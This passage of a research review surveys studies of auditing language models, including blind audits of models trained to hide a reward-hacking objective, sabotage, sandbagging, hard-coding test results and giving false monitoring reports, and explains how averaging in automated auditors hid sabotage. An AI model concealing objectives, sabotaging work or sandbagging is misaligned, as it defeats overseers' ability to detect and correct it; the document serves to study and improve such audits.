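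These results don't measure how well people would do. None of the judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and a mathematician might see at once why a wrong sign in a coordinate matters. But the trained judges had learned from many solutions in which every step's importance was known, an advantage human reviewers never get. Their failure on correct solutions suggests that the text leaves out some of the information about which steps matter, so a person reading the same text couldn't recover it either.

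In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about the reasoning of two models on primary-school word problems. For each question, participants saw a highlighted sentence and had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the highlighted one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a significant difference.

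Agreement between participants did not help much in identifying correct answers either. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Scores depended more on which model wrote the reasoning than on which participant read it. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's.

The task was stranger than a real review. In one question, the highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was the sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that sentence, the model would have started with what to find first. This changes the order of the model's sentences but doesn't necessarily affect the answer. The models solved all of these problems correctly, so a person could misjudge such links between sentences and still recognise a bad reason for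 an answer.

Du and colleagues measured effects on the final answer but tested only language models. Levy and colleagues did test people, but they measured effects on the next sentence rather than the final answer. A better test would ask people which steps changed the final answer. In the meantime, a reviewer who suspects that a model relied on a particular hint can remove it from the question and run the model again several times. This check doesn't require the reasoning text to be complete.

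## Blind audits of language models by human investigators

Investigating a model is harder when the reviewer has no particular hint or feature to suspect. Researchers use a *blind audit* to test whether people can still do it. One group trains a language model to have a defect, and a separate group of auditors investigates the model without being told what the defect is. The first group knows the defect, so it can check the auditors' conclusions and thereby test the auditors and their methods.

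Auditors usually have more time and better tools than the reviewers described in earlier sections. They can question the model for hours, inspect its internal features and sometimes search its training data. The defect they are looking for is usually a tendency to behave in a certain way, rather than reliance on one spurious feature.

### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how four of the company's teams audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers who trained it invented 52 biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model that reward models have these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five as well. Since the 52 behaviours had nothing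 in common except that these biases would reward them, the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

The teams began with an open-ended investigation. The organisers then showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams correctly attributed the behaviour to the reward model's biases and identified the full list of biases. They succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described them. The only team without access to the training data failed.

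That team's failure suggests that the data mattered, but one team's result can't separate the effect of the missing data from that of skill or luck. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. No team judged a model without a defect, so the audit can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Real defects may be harder to trace, because Anthropic does not expect every one to have a small set of documents that fully explains it.

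### Searching the text or inspecting the features

The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher's team used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They gave the model a sentence about an AI system with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One responded to training documents about the reward model's biases.

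This looked like a way to uncover knowledge the model would not state. Anthropic then searched the training data for the same sentence using *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the crucial documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so a search could match them without using the model.

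Searching the training data failed when the query was an example of the strange behaviour. If the model adds chocolate to an omelette and an auditor searches for text resembling the recipe, the search returns other recipes, because the omelette recipe doesn't mention reward models. But features for reward-model biases were active alongside features for cooking while the model wrote such a recipe. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that these features had caused the model to add the chocolate. Starting from an example of the behaviour is probably closer to a real audit, where people may notice something odd long before they have a theory about it.

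An auditor might still not recognise the important feature. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same hidden objective. Their autoencoder, unlike the one in the original audit, had not learned from the documents about biases, but they still found a feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases. In the original Llama model, however, that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who interpreted the feature from those examples would have little reason to think of reward models. The researchers did not run an audit with people, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

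### Five models in two hours

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They prepared five models. Three would sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not been trained to hide it. The other two were not saboteurs.

An automated auditor, a language model that tests another model in many invented situations, produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. It scored and summarised every transcript, then wrote an overall report. A human researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results.

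The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% probability of being one and each of the others less than 50%. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, or once in 10 if the researcher knew there were three saboteurs. One of the two sound models gave a clearly false report when its task was to monitor another system. The researcher looked for more examples of clear sabotage by that model but could not confirm any.

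### How averaging obscured the evidence

On its own, the automated auditor identified only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Its overall reports missed the other two, whose average scores were no worse than those of the sound models. Yet it had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts. It lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour.

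An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the auditor scores 2,100 transcripts from 1 to 10 for bad behaviour. A sound model averages 3, with a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur gets the same scores except in 20 transcripts, where it scores 10 instead of 3. Its average rises by

**20 × (10 − 3) / 2,100 ≈ 0.07**

Two identical models would often show a difference that large by chance. But a person who sorts the transcripts by score and reads from the top will probably find the sabotage quickly, and the researcher found most of the evidence this way.

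Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the sound models had behaved as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released. But the two sound models also scored significantly worse than Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who rejected every model that scored worse than the released one would have rejected all five, including the two sound ones.

The audit was easier than it might have been because the sabotaging models acted openly, and sometimes sabotaged coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. A model that did only slightly poor work would be harder to catch, since each example could look like an ordinary mistake. Reading individual transcripts would then help less, and auditors would need to measure average performance. A model might also behave well whenever it detected that it was being tested.

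### An audit that the investigators lost

Auditors did much worse against models that concealed their defect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an audit led by the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on tests, by imitating a weaker model. The other three were sound, but the group that prepared them had given two of these odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

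A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer could restore its full performance, and this exposed a sandbagger the auditors had missed. But they became less sure about the one they had already caught. The table compares their verdicts with those in the two-hour audit.

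| Audit | Defective models caught | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Before they could train the models, the auditors were confident that only one was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger. Training was an imperfect test because it sometimes improved the sound models too. The auditors also ran out of time, and later analysis suggested that more training would probably have let them clear one of the sound models and identify the second sandbagger.

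These numbers are too small to give reliable hit rates or false-alarm rates. Still, the false alarms show why an audit should include models that are sound but look strange.

### A larger group of auditors

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) had enough auditors to measure both rates, although the auditors examined records of research rather than models. A human expert carried out ten experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. The 25 auditors completed 104 audits. They had 90 minutes for each, with help from AI, and could run their own experiments. They knew each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

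Auditors estimated the probability that a record was sabotaged. If estimates of 54% or more count as rejections, they rejected 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of sound ones. With a threshold of 30%, they rejected 82% of sabotaged records and 73% of sound ones. A sabotaged record received a higher estimate than a sound one about 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If 1% of records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of those rated 50% or higher would be sabotaged.

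The auditors were worse at explaining what was wrong. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their opportunities, and for 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification. Auditors who found one flaw could still miss others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws.

The best AI auditors probably did better than people, even though the AI auditors could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, averaged over all 33, compared with 17% for people. The difference could be due to chance.

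### Automated auditors

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. This makes it hard to test whether a tool helps, since the same team can't investigate the same model with and without it. An AI auditor can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI auditor had solved the hidden-objective audit in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same audit while developing the auditor.

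Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested an AI auditor on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had been trained not to confess it. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, each time making at most ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

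The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The three best tools, which used another language model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. When the auditor had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, it succeeded in about 35% of runs. The techniques could help, but the auditor did not use them enough or did not use them well.

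Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The model that Anthropic's four teams investigated had also learned about the biases from documents, so it may have been a relatively easy target.

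Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped expose a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools raised that number to 14 or 15.

Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the auditor missed its meaning. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features about input and output formats in programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one.

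Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that an AI auditor rewarded for concerning findings learned to invent them. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models with no planted behaviour in the training. Their best auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the situation and comparing the answers, as Pfungst had done with Clever Hans.

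Even an auditor that makes many mistakes can help estimate how common a problem is. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on records of AI agents at work. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging. If the hit rate h and false-alarm rate f are known, and the auditor flags a share q of all records, the share that are really bad is

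**b = (q − f) / (h − f)**

If 80% of bad records (h) and 5% of good records (f) are flagged in the test, and 6.5% of the new records (q) are flagged, then the estimated share of new records that are bad (b) is 2%. This estimate is useful even though only about a quarter of the flagged records are bad. It depends on h and f being the same in the new records as in the test.

### Planted defects and natural ones

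Researchers plant defects in a model so that they can check investigators' answers, but planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces inside it than ordinary training would.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the names had caused most of them.

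The researchers then asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. The tools' output usually included references to both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

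Predicting the effect of a suggested edit is a different task from finding an unknown defect, so the tools could still help an auditor decide what to investigate.
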